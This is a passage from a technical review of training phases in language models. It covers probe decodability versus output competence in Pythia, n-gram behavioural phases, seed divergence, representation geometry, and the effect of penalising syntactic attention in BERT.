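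The window for Pythia does not depend much on how the researchers broke the readout into patterns, since 20 of 21 versions of the analysis selected it. It is less secure in the largest model, Pythia-6.9B. When the researchers resampled the patterns 400 times, they got the same window 370 times for Pythia-160M but only 222 times for Pythia-6.9B. Some of the readout's development also falls outside the window. In Pythia-160M, rows for words of the same broad category, such as animals, became separable from the rest between steps 128 and 1,000, and more than half of the 35 categories were separable by step 256.

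The window opens at the checkpoint where the agreement probe already performs well and covers the steps over which the output catches up. This timing would fit a readout that delays competence. But the learning rate also stops rising at step 1,430, and many other things change early in training, so the timing alone can't establish a cause.

For that reason, He and colleagues trained four small models of 31 million weights each, starting from the same initial weights and using the same text in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate. The typical pattern in the readout peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, step 64 with the usual rate, and step 32 with four times the usual rate. In the fourth, they halved the period over which the learning rate rises, and the peak stayed at step 64.

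They then compared a probe with the model's output on a coarse property of the next token, its frequency class (one of four). Among the three runs that differed in the readout's learning rate, the gap at steps 256 and 512 was largest in the slow run and smallest in the fast one. At step 512 it was smaller still in the fourth run, where the learning rate rose faster in every part of the network. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slow run and by step 1,024 in the others. The runs' final losses were within 0.06 of each other, although at step 128 the fast run's loss had been 1.20 lower than the normal run's. Two networks can therefore end up about equally good after gaps of quite different lengths.

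This is the best evidence that the gap has a cause that researchers can manipulate, but it has several limits, most of which He and colleagues state. They trained each small model once and stopped after 10 billion tokens. The readout holds about 42% of the weights in these models but about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing that rate also changes the internal states, because the training signal reaches them through the readout. The gap in these runs concerns word frequency, so nobody has yet shown that a faster readout makes models produce correct verbs earlier.

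### An order that could hardly be reversed

In the test of "is" against "are", the model chooses "are" when *h*·(*w*_are − *w*_is) is positive. A linear probe predicts "plural" when *w·h + b* is positive. The model's output is therefore a linear probe with *w* = *w*_are − *w*_is and *b* = 0. The best linear probe of the same states must be at least as accurate as the output, whatever happened during training.

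This makes decodability before competence one of Brainerd's measurement sequences, in which the later achievement consists of the earlier one plus something more. A model could not reliably produce verbs that agree with their subjects in number if the subject's number could not be decoded from its last internal state.

A probe fit to limited data can still fall short of the best possible probe, and competence may then appear to come before decodability. In the small models, the output beat the probe on frequency classes from step 2,048 onward. He et al. conclude that the probe does not mark an upper limit late in training. They are surely right, but Brainerd's examiners would also have blamed the test if a child had seemed able to multiply but not to add.

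Whether decodability comes before competence can be tested when the decoded information is used to produce the answer but is not the answer itself. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe a case where competence seems at first to come before decodability. They trained small transformers on sequences of two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris". Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. Within 1,000 batches, the model gave the correct attribute more than 99% of the time on true sequences. A linear probe could classify the first statement as true or false only after about 7,500 batches.

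This model did not need to represent truth before it could state facts. But recalling an attribute requires different information from recognising a false statement. The model does need to recognise falsehood to become less confident about the second attribute after a false first statement. It acquired that skill at roughly the same time as the probe began to succeed, so there is almost no gap between decodability and the relevant skill.

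The same study gives a reason for the long wait. If the model knows whether a sequence is true, its average loss on the second attribute can fall by at most

−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits, where *ρ* is the share of true sequences. That is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. As this would suggest, a higher share of true sequences delayed the point at which truth became decodable, and in networks that had to learn all their weights it never became decodable when every sequence was true. Ravfogel and colleagues saw facts come before truth again in small transformers trained on ordinary sentences. An order that follows from the value of the information in the data tells us more about learning than one that follows from the definition of the tests.

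### How the gap varies between tasks

The agreement test determines the order but not the length of the gap, so the output could have become competent at the same step that the information became decodable. For simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B, the output was at chance at step 512 and had risen by step 1,000. There is no released checkpoint between those steps, so the gap may have lasted several hundred steps or far fewer, but most of it falls within the first 0.7% of training.

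For other tasks, He and colleagues found anything from no clear gap to one that never closed. These are results for Pythia-6.9B:

| Task | Probe before training | Probe at the end | Model's output at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "The author that the senators admire" (likes/like) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| "The author that admires the senators" (likes/like) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
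| Who received the ring, of two people named | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The two tasks with "author" and "senators" use the same verbs, so the readout rows for those verbs can't explain why one gap is larger than the other. For reflexive pronouns, as in "Katherine can't help herself", the probe and the output improved together. Between steps 512 and 2,000, the probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.85 and the output's from 0.48 to 0.90.

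At step 2,000, Pythia-6.9B has already closed the gap between decodability and competence for simple agreement. It has never had a clear gap for reflexive pronouns, and its gap for sentences with relative clauses remains at the end of training. Because the gap differs across tasks, it does not mark a single phase of the whole network. At most, these results support a temporary condition of one model on one task. Where the gap never closes, the condition is not temporary, because the model does not go on to another phase.

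The tasks are also fairly lenient about the output, because the researchers compare the scores of only two tokens. In the sentences where the author admires the senators, the finished model scores the right verb above the wrong one 75% of the time, but never gives it the highest score in the vocabulary. Someone who required the highest score for competence would find a longer gap for the same model and sentences.

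### When a probe succeeds too easily

A gap between decodability and competence is also informative only if the probe's score reflects what the model has computed. In the two-number comparison task, a probe scores 0.86 before the network has learned anything. He et al. suggest that the probe learns a value for each number from its token. A linear probe could then subtract one value from the other, doing the comparison itself. The high score shows that the state records which numbers were in the prompt, but not that the model has computed which is greater. The "persistent gap" for numbers may therefore not be a failure to express a result the model has computed.

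Untrained networks can support such probes because random weights mix the input in many ways, some of which happen to be useful. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, measured this effect in eight language models. They gave the models text descriptions of engineering sketches, listing lines and circles with their coordinates. They tested one probe on identifying how two parts of a sketch were related, such as parallel or tangent, and another on whether the whole sketch had too few constraints, just enough or too many.

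The score, macro-F1, combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. For the sketch as a whole, the trained models scored 0.718–0.739, where chance is 0.333. Untrained copies of the same models scored 0.676–0.690, so most of the gap above chance is not evidence that the models learned about constraints in training. For the relation between two parts, training made a larger difference, raising scores from 0.475–0.546 to 0.678–0.720. The probe for the whole sketch still scored higher in every trained model, although training had raised its score less.

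That last comparison can mislead because chance levels differ between the tasks. The gain over the untrained network is a safer measure. It is 0.041–0.051 for whole sketches and 0.174–0.220 for pairs.

The untrained baseline can also differ between targets within one task. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation? (2026)* used linear probes to locate objects in images from the internal states of DINOv3, a vision model. On the trained model, the probes accounted for 88% of the variation in position on average. With random weights, they accounted for 41% for people but only 17% for the smaller animals. A single baseline for the whole model would have been too low for people or too high for the smaller animals.

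A probe with many adjustable weights may fit any labels, so researchers also train it on shuffled labels and subtract that score. In the task with pairs, Liang and colleagues found differences of 0.558–0.597, so the probes were not merely fitting noise. Untrained networks would still pass this control, however, because random weights can carry real information about the input. The control also doesn't show whether a probe reads off an answer or computes it. To test this, Liang and colleagues gave the raw coordinates to other kinds of classifier. A linear one scored 0.372 on pairs, but a more flexible one, built from many decision trees, reached 0.697, about as high as the probes on trained models. The relation was already in the input, and training had put it into a form that a linear probe could use.

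These were finished models, so the results can't show when anything developed during training. They matter for probing early checkpoints because a network at step 128 is still close to its random starting point. A claim that information "becomes decodable" at some step should be based on a rise above the step 0 score for that task.

### When a probe fails

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the information is absent. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-it small mazes described in text, each with two possible first moves that lead along separate branches to different rewards. The model was competent, choosing the better move in all 60 of the simplest mazes and in 48 of 60 deeper ones. Sion then tested whether a probe could identify a state on the branch the model had not chosen, having fixed the design and the standard for success in advance.

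The probe had to pick the right state out of six for both mazes in a pair. It did so for 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple classifier given only features of the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%.

This result is weak evidence of competence without decodable information, because later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named right beside the chosen move. The probe compared the model's internal state with a fixed vector for each candidate's name, and those vectors were unsuitable. Other probes decoded the model's choice from the same internal states with 97–100% accuracy.

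A new probe using vectors taken from the context of the maze succeeded on about 69% of pairs, but this result was uninformative for a different reason. Only two states lay at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a classifier could identify the state on the chosen branch and pick the other by elimination. A control that did this succeeded on 82% of pairs. Sion then redesigned the mazes to prevent elimination. The probe now passed its checks on the chosen branch, but on the unchosen branch it was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

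Even this last result does not show a reversal, because a model might pick the better move without tracking states on the other branch. To show one, researchers would need a task that cannot be done without the information, and a probe that fails to find that information despite having passed checks on similar information. Without such checks, they can explain away any inconvenient result by calling the probe too weak.

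Whether researchers can decode information also depends on where in the network they look and what kind of probe they use. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, a linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones just after a step that rescales every internal state to a standard size, but not just before it. The rescaling made information that was already present linearly decodable. In a simplified version of the model, states for true sequences are shorter than those for false ones, and the rescaling turns that difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

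### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

Probes only show that information is present. Changing something inside the model can show whether the model itself can perform the task. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this with image generators during training. They call a hidden ability "competence" and its display in response to a prompt "performance", which differs from how this report uses the terms.

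They trained small models to draw large red, large blue and small red circles on request, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs drew them almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. They also tried strengthening the colour in the request, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Separately, they added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request. With either method, all five runs could draw small blue circles from about step 6,000.

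The order is again not very surprising, because a model that responds to an ordinary request for blue will usually respond to an exaggerated one. But in every run, two different methods began to work at about the same step and neither worked much before then, which the definitions do not guarantee. If the interventions had supplied the ability, they should have worked earlier. The change at step 6,000 is therefore a good candidate for a real event in these networks.

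The end of the interval is much less regular, coming at about step 8,000 in some runs and not at all in others. In a test with photographs of faces, interventions could make the models draw women with hats from around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts never did so in 2 million steps. Park and colleagues conclude that the delay before an ordinary prompt works can be arbitrarily long. If so, only the beginning of the "able but not yet responsive" interval is well defined.

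They suggest that the delay reflects the time the model needs to connect prompts with representations it can already use. This would be similar to a slow readout, but at the input instead of the output. To test it, they took the part of the fully trained network that processes the prompt and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, this let the model draw small blue circles from about the same training step as the other interventions did, but in other runs it did not. The explanation may therefore fit only some runs, even though all of them had the same design and data.

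Park and colleagues also propose that models in general acquire such abilities suddenly, but most of their evidence comes from simple shapes. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) analyses how networks combine what they have learned to draw conclusions they were never trained on. It suggests that gradual improvement, lasting failure and sudden success could all come from the same learning process, depending on how the training data are organised. The sudden change near step 6,000 may therefore reflect the use of circles of two sizes and two colours as much as any general property of image generators.

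### Closing the gap

If the information in a model's states is nearly usable, a little extra training should be enough for the model to use it in its output. Liang and colleagues tested this on three of their models, using the task of naming the relation between two parts of a sketch. The models' outputs scored 0.089–0.141, around the chance level of 0.125, while probes on the same examples scored about 0.7. After fine-tuning on only 400 examples, the outputs scored 0.637–0.699. Decision trees trained on the same 400 examples, but without the models' internal states, scored at most 0.484.

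The models' internal states clearly helped. But Liang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can alter those states as well as their connection to the output, so the quick improvement does not prove that the models already had the relation and were failing to express it. In a more targeted intervention, the researchers pushed the internal states from the average for unrelated parts towards the average for parallel ones, but this switched the output to "parallel" no more reliably than pushing in random directions did.

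Freezing everything except the readout might avoid the problem, but for verb agreement it would add nothing to the probe's result. Training just the rows for "is" and "are" on labelled sentences would be the same as fitting a linear probe, so it would close the gap whenever the probe succeeds.

A more informative test would be to freeze the rest of Pythia-6.9B at step 512 and train the whole readout on ordinary text. The rows for "is" and "are" would then have to work in every context where those words occur, as in normal training. If the model soon chose the right verbs, its immature readout would explain the earlier mistakes, without relying on the two scores that defined the gap. The failed readout swaps at step 512 suggest that it might not, because its internal states would have to change first.

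## Do the same phases recur across runs and across measurements?

If a training phase is a natural kind, other networks with similar training should go through it, and unrelated measurements should place its boundaries at about the same steps. Recurrence across runs is fairly well supported in language models, because models of very different designs change their predictions in the same order. Agreement between measurements is harder to judge. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, where many boundaries fall between steps 256 and 2,000. Pythia has few checkpoints in that range, and its learning rate is still rising for most of it.

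### Models that imitate longer and longer n-grams

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely language models follow simple n-gram rules at different points in training. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words. A unigram model ignores context and predicts each word in proportion to how common it is. A bigram model uses the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four.

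The researchers examined 1,418 checkpoints. Some came from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and others from GPT-2 models trained on a different collection of text. They also trained six small models of each of three designs, the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention heads to look back at earlier tokens. None of the test sentences appeared in any model's training data.

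In every design, the correlation between the model's word probabilities and unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. From step 80 onward, the 18 new models' probabilities correlated with one another at 0.93 or above, even across designs. Unlike phases defined by induction heads, this sequence recurs in networks without attention heads.

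The researchers then predicted each word's log-probability from three quantities: its unigram probability, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They describe three phases. In Phase 1, the influence of unigram probability rises to a peak. In Phase 2, it falls while the influence of 5-gram probability grows. In Phase 3, both change more slowly.

Together, the three quantities explain 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions at the unigram peak, depending on the model. The share they explain drops sharply afterwards, but it stays above 50% even in the largest models.

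The order of the phases is much more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally enter the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model enters them later than the smaller one. The amount of training text doesn't explain the differences either. The 18 new models went through all three phases within 2 billion tokens, which is about what Pythia is trained on in its first 1,000 steps.

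### One progression or several phases?

Michaelov and colleagues found five peaks because they compared the models with five lengths of n-gram. If they had included 6-grams, they might well have found a sixth. Similarly, a train from London to Edinburgh is always closest to Peterborough first, then York, then Newcastle, even if it never stops or changes speed, and the number of closest approaches depends on how many towns are on the list. The peaks show that all the models develop along a similar path, but not that their development pauses at any point.

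The boundary between Phases 1 and 2 is better defined than most because it is a peak, which falls at the same training step whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic. But a quantity can peak without any change in the process behind it. Suppose a radioactive substance A decays into B, and B decays into C at the same rate. The amount of B is proportional to *t*e^(−*t*), where *t* is time in units of the average lifetime of an atom of A. It peaks at *t* = 1, although both substances decay by the same rule throughout. The start of Phase 3 is an even weaker boundary because it marks only a slowdown.

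The period around the unigram peak is the best candidate for a real phase. In some models, three simple quantities account for almost everything about the predictions at that point, and word frequency is the most important. Word frequencies give the best predictions a model can make without using context, which would explain why different networks reach this point. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive cause of the whole sequence of phases. On Boyd's account, such a cause would be enough to make the phase a natural kind, because the mechanism that holds a cluster of properties together can lie in the training process.

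For longer n-grams, a continuous progression is the simpler description. The influence of word frequency never disappears, and it remains larger in small models than in large ones. A model late in training therefore combines several rules in changing proportions, much as a network midway through grokking contains both a memorised solution and a general one.

### Runs that converge and then part

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found further evidence for an early stage without context by comparing runs with each other. If two models give a possible next token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

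Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)),

summed over all the tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the models make identical predictions. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and about 4,700 positions in a text, for five sizes of Pythia model with up to 410 million weights.

Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they become much more alike as they all learn how common each token is. They grow apart until about step 2,000, then slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster, while the smallest ones finish about as different from each other as they started.

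The loss falls steadily during all four phases, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models become both more accurate and less alike. This can happen if each model learns a different part of the language first. Similarly, two students who always give the most common answer agree completely, but if one then learns history and the other geography, both get more answers right and agree less often.

Before step 256, the divergence between models also hardly varied across contexts, as one would expect if the models weren't using context. This result doesn't depend on comparing the models with n-grams, so it supports the idea of a distinct early stage. But runs that develop in the same way can still end up with different models. On rare tokens, the models' predictions differed more after training than before it.

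The pattern was broadly similar when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence in a pair. The MultiBERT models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, also grew apart and then became more alike. The researchers could not check the first two phases in MultiBERT because it has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* tests recurrence on a larger scale, with ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. Each seed changes the initial weights and how the training program divides the text into batches. The researchers fitted hidden Markov models to 14 statistics of the weights, as Hu and colleagues had done for smaller networks, and used five states at every size so they could compare the results.

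In 48 of the 50 runs, the states came in the same order and no run went back to an earlier state. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. Both runs entered the third state too early and never moved from it to the fourth. They had sudden spikes in loss and were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their comparison, so their results for that size may partly reflect an unusual run.

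Slow, steady drift could also explain this apparently strong evidence for recurring phases. On average, the 14-million-weight models changed state at steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, so the last four states each lasted about 33,000 to 36,000 steps. A hidden Markov model would divide a steady drift into states of roughly equal length like these. The lengths are less even in the larger models. But if all seeds drift at about the same rate, they will change state at about the same times, whether or not the network has any phases.

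The method is also poorly suited to finding early phases. Of the 154 checkpoints in each run, 143 come from step 1,000 or later, so the hidden Markov model can fit the data well overall even if it fits the first 1,000 steps poorly. *PolyPythias* places the first three transitions before step 10,000, but most of the steps it lists for them are much later.

The states do separate normal runs from abnormal ones. For the 410-million-weight models, the number of checkpoints spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy, compared with 3% to 75% for the other sizes. The 99% figure is so high partly because two of the ten runs were much worse than the rest. With ten runs and four counts that can vary freely, even meaningless counts would account for about 44% of the variation on average.

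Better evidence comes from hidden Markov models fitted to networks with 31, 70 or 160 million weights, which also picked out the two bad runs at the largest size. An instability in training may therefore leave similar signs in networks of different sizes. The researchers had hoped to use these signs to stop bad runs early, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict them reliably.

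*PolyPythias* also measured how often runs with different seeds chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and had settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. The researchers suspect that the runs agree early because they all start with the same wrong default answer. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar rise and fall, but their peak came at step 256, so the two measures differ by a factor of about four on when runs are most alike.

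### Runs that fall into two groups

In *PolyPythias*, most runs are similar and a few are outliers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes tasks on which runs fall into two groups. The paper examines model size and training data mix, not change during training, but its finding matters for anyone who combines runs to find phases.

In one experiment, small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. New sentences showed which rule a model had learned, with a score of 100% meaning the grammatical rule. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, the scores formed a single group around 70%.

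These situations can produce the same average. If 70% of the six-layer models scored 100% and the others scored 0%, they would average 70%, the same as the three-layer models, even though no six-layer model would score near 70%. Comparing training losses, the usual check on whether runs are similar, could miss the split too. When the researchers retrained part of the language model Qwen2.5 from 80 random starting points, the runs fell into separate groups on multiple-choice questions, but their training losses formed a single group.

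Using the most common result instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because it can make a gradual change look sudden. The researchers trained models of each size from 200 random seeds on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually and average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common accuracy jumped when successful runs began to outnumber failed ones.

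The median has the same weakness. Suppose the share of seeds that have learned some skill rises steadily from 40% at step 10,000 to 60% at step 20,000. The median run switches from failure to success at step 15,000, even though no more seeds learn the skill at that step than at any other in this range. The median can therefore suggest that runs change at the same step when they don't. A claim that a phase recurs should come with the share of runs that go through it and the spread of steps at which they do.

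### The geometry of internal states

Other researchers look for phases in how a model's internal states are spread out. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the last internal state for each of thousands of texts and found the perpendicular directions in which these states varied most. If *pᵢ* is the share of the total variation along direction *i*, their first measure, RankMe, is

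exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

RankMe is an effective number of directions. If the variation is spread equally over four directions, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 70% of it and three others have 10% each, RankMe is about 2.6. The second measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variation falls from one direction to the next. It is the value of *α* for which the variation along direction *i* is roughly proportional to *i*^(−*α*). If *α* = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth as much variation as the first, and if *α* = 2, it has a hundredth.

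Li and colleagues found three phases in both Pythia and OLMo-2 models. In the warmup phase, while the learning rate is rising, the states collapse onto a few directions. In the entropy-seeking phase, they spread out again, and RankMe doubles or triples. In the compression-seeking phase, the variation becomes more concentrated in the leading directions. The pattern also appeared in earlier layers and with different sets of texts.

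The phases correspond to changes in behaviour. The Pythia models matched the statistics of short word sequences most closely late in the entropy-seeking phase, while most of their improvement on a set of trivia questions came in the compression-seeking phase. But Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. In Pythia-6.9B, the correlation between RankMe and accuracy on science questions was −0.89. Even a correlation that strong doesn't show that one causes the other, since Fischer's group found one about as strong between classification skill and shoe size in young children.

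When the researchers removed the ten directions with the most variation from Pythia-1B's states, its accuracy on the science questions hardly changed, from 84% to 85%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 23%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. The directions that most influence RankMe are therefore not the ones most needed for this task, which raises a further doubt about what the measures capture.

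Li and colleagues also propose a cause, based on a linear toy model in which some classes were much more common than others and the internal states had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models have both features, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has more tokens than the internal state has dimensions. The toy model went through all three phases, separating the common classes first and fitting the rare ones into the same few directions later. Without either feature, it still went through the first two phases but never the third.

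This mechanism would explain why the phases recur in models with different training data, although a linear model leaves out most of what happens in a transformer. The number of phases may still grow with longer training. Li and colleagues saw signs of further expansion and compression late in the training of OLMo-2-7B.

Song and colleagues use a different kind of geometry, based on two quantities for each document at each layer. The first is how far the document's average state lies from that of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The second is the effective number of directions in that variation, 1/Σ *pᵢ*², which is about 1.9 for shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, where RankMe gave 2.6. They plot the two quantities against each other and follow each document through the layers. In eight trained models, the paths all ended in one central region, which they call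 the working phase. Most paths in untrained networks drifted towards the area around it, which they call the drifting phase.

Pythia-1.4B would have three phases if position were the only criterion, because its later layers are in the central region at step 0, outside it at step 256 and back inside it by step 512. Song and colleagues count two. They group step 0 with step 256 in the drifting phase because of a measure they call inertia, the extent to which a document's movement between two layers continues into the next layer. Inertia is about 0.29 in untrained networks and near zero in trained ones, and in Pythia-1.4B it drops between steps 256 and 512.

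The drop in inertia coincides with the return to the central region, but these measurements are not independent because both come from the same paths on the same diagram. A third quantity from those paths, the rate at which neighbouring paths converge, became positive without a jump. The training result also comes from a single run.

### Where the boundaries fall in Pythia

Pythia is the only family of models in which so many researchers have dated changes by different methods:

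| What changes | Model size | Training steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between seeds | 14M–410M | About 16, 256 and 2,000 | Fehlauer and colleagues |
| Position and inertia of internal states | 1.4B | Between 256 and 512 | Song and colleagues |
| Readout: largest overall movement | 160M–6.9B | Interval ending at 256 or 512 | He and colleagues |
| Readout: reorganisation of its patterns | 160M–6.9B | 512 to about 1,600 | He and colleagues |
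| Induction heads | Seven models | Sharp rise around 1,000 | Yin and Steinhardt |
| End of the collapse in internal states | 160M–12B | Around the end of the rise in learning rate | Li and colleagues |
| Learning rate stops rising | All | 1,430 | Training settings |
| States of the weight statistics | 14M–160M | 2,000–7,000; 18,000–42,000; 58,000–72,000; 94,000–108,000 | *PolyPythias* |
| Effect of term frequency on accuracy | 2.8B and above | After 65,000 | Biderman and colleagues |

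Most of the early boundaries lie between steps 256 and 2,000. How surprising this is depends on the time scale. A boundary placed at a random step would have about a 1.2% chance of landing in that range. On a logarithmic axis the chance rises to about 17%, because the range covers three of the 17 doublings between step 1 and the end of training.

Pythia's only saved checkpoints in this stretch are at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000, which makes the agreement look closer than it is. These checkpoints still separate some of the changes. The readout matrix moves most before step 512, but its patterns reorganise mostly after that step, so the two measures give different dates.

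The later boundaries agree much less. The third change of state in *PolyPythias* occurs near step 65,000, where Biderman and colleagues found that term frequency began to matter. However, the two results come from models of different sizes, and the states may only be divisions of a steady, continuous change.

### The learning rate as a shared cause

Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430 and then slowly falls, which could make unrelated changes seem to happen together. Suppose the learning rate rises linearly from zero, and progress on some skill is *s*/(*s* + *c*), where *s* is the sum of the learning rates so far and *c* is a constant. With a constant learning rate, *s* would be proportional to the step number, so reaching 90% would take 81 times as many steps as reaching 10%. During the rise, *s* is proportional to the square of the step number, so it takes only nine times as many,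 and every such change looks half as long on a logarithmic axis.

Some of the measures seem to follow the learning rate. *PolyPythias* reports that the directions in which probes find linguistic information change fastest around step 2,000 and more slowly afterward, roughly in line with the learning rate. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the rising learning rate may have distorted the early phases they found.

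When He and colleagues halved the length of the rise in a small model, the readout still peaked at step 64. But the rise ends much later in both versions, at step 715 or 1,430, so the experiment provides little evidence about boundaries near the end of the rise.

The learning rate can't explain everything that happens in this stretch of training. A rising learning rate might make induction heads form earlier, but it would not make the two heads in the circuit depend on each other. Olsson and colleagues found that this dependence is at least part of the reason for the delay.

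Some of the measures probably agree because they respond to the same change in the network. While a model ignores context, its predictions are close to word frequencies, and models trained from different seeds make nearly the same predictions. Its internal states should also differ little between texts, which may be part of the collapse that Li and colleagues found. All of this should change as the model begins to use context. If so, the stage before the model uses context is a cluster of properties with a plausible cause, and it is the best candidate in these studies for a phase that recurs.

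The dates fit this account only partly. Runs with different seeds begin to grow apart at about step 256, but Li and colleagues describe the collapse as lasting while the learning rate rises, and in Pythia it rises for more than a thousand steps after that. Induction heads also appear well after step 256. The crowded stretch therefore probably contains at least two events, the first use of context and the formation of induction heads, and treating it as a single transition would combine them.

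### Agreement and disagreement in other networks

Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, report that two very different measures show the same transition during training. In one test, they slightly changed the weights at different points in training. The network's response was chaotic early in training and stable later. In the other test, they tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. After the transition, the kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow range of directions.

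The first of these tests is a small intervention, so its result cannot come from how someone plotted a curve. But if the learning rate falls during a run, later steps change the network less, which could make both measures stabilize. Repeating the tests at a constant learning rate would show whether the two measures still agree.

Rajpal and Goodman found two measures that do not share a phase boundary but change in a consistent order. The similarity of representations across networks reached its halfway point at about epoch 8, about 32 epochs before the measure of how well a representation predicts its own future reached its own. Similarity was not the later of the two in any of their 20 groups of networks.

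The way they dated the changes nearly guarantees that order. The measure of prediction falls until about epoch 10, and they count its rise only from that low point, so it could hardly have reached halfway by epoch 8. The measure was also still rising when training stopped at epoch 100, so a longer run would have produced a larger total rise, a later halfway point and a wider gap. Dating the second change from the point where the measure stops falling would put it at about epoch 10, almost as early as the first.

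## Can a phase be moved, skipped or removed?

The remaining test of a phase is to intervene in training. Some experiments change when a development occurs. A faster readout shortened the gap between decodability and competence, and smeared keys made in-context learning appear sooner. Other experiments try to remove a phase altogether.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT and the related MultiBERT models fill in missing words. When BERT has to predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that "builds ugly nests", the most useful words are the verb "builds" and the adjective "ugly". In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in such grammatical relations, a pattern known as syntactic attention structure.

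Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked the pattern through three training runs. For each kind of grammatical relation, they took the best attention head and measured how often its strongest attention linked a word to the word it depends on. This score rose sharply in a brief window while the loss was falling steeply, then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the model then improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of identifying the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. BLiMP's definition does not require specialised heads, so the tests alone do not guarantee this order.

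To find out whether the heads mattered, the researchers changed what the model was trained to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive *λ* penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. With *λ* = 0.001 and 400 linked pairs in a passage, a model can lower its total loss by 0.24 if it reduces the attention on each pair from 0.8 to 0.2. These were the results after 100,000 steps, where GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which each model received some further training:

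| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, BLiMP scores no longer rose sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the scores support a weaker claim. Guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalised models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The researchers acknowledge that these models eventually represent some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty also discourages attention to the most relevant words, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to missing information rather than missing specialised heads.

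Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve BLiMP scores, and among ordinary runs with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention scored no higher. Syntactic attention therefore looks more like a precondition for high scores than a cause whose effect grows with its strength.

The penalty also led the models to learn a competing strategy for the task. Their loss dropped abruptly at around step 6,000, earlier than the main drop in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues call this the onset of an alternative strategy, and suggest that the model was using the whole passage with little regard for which words were close to the missing one.

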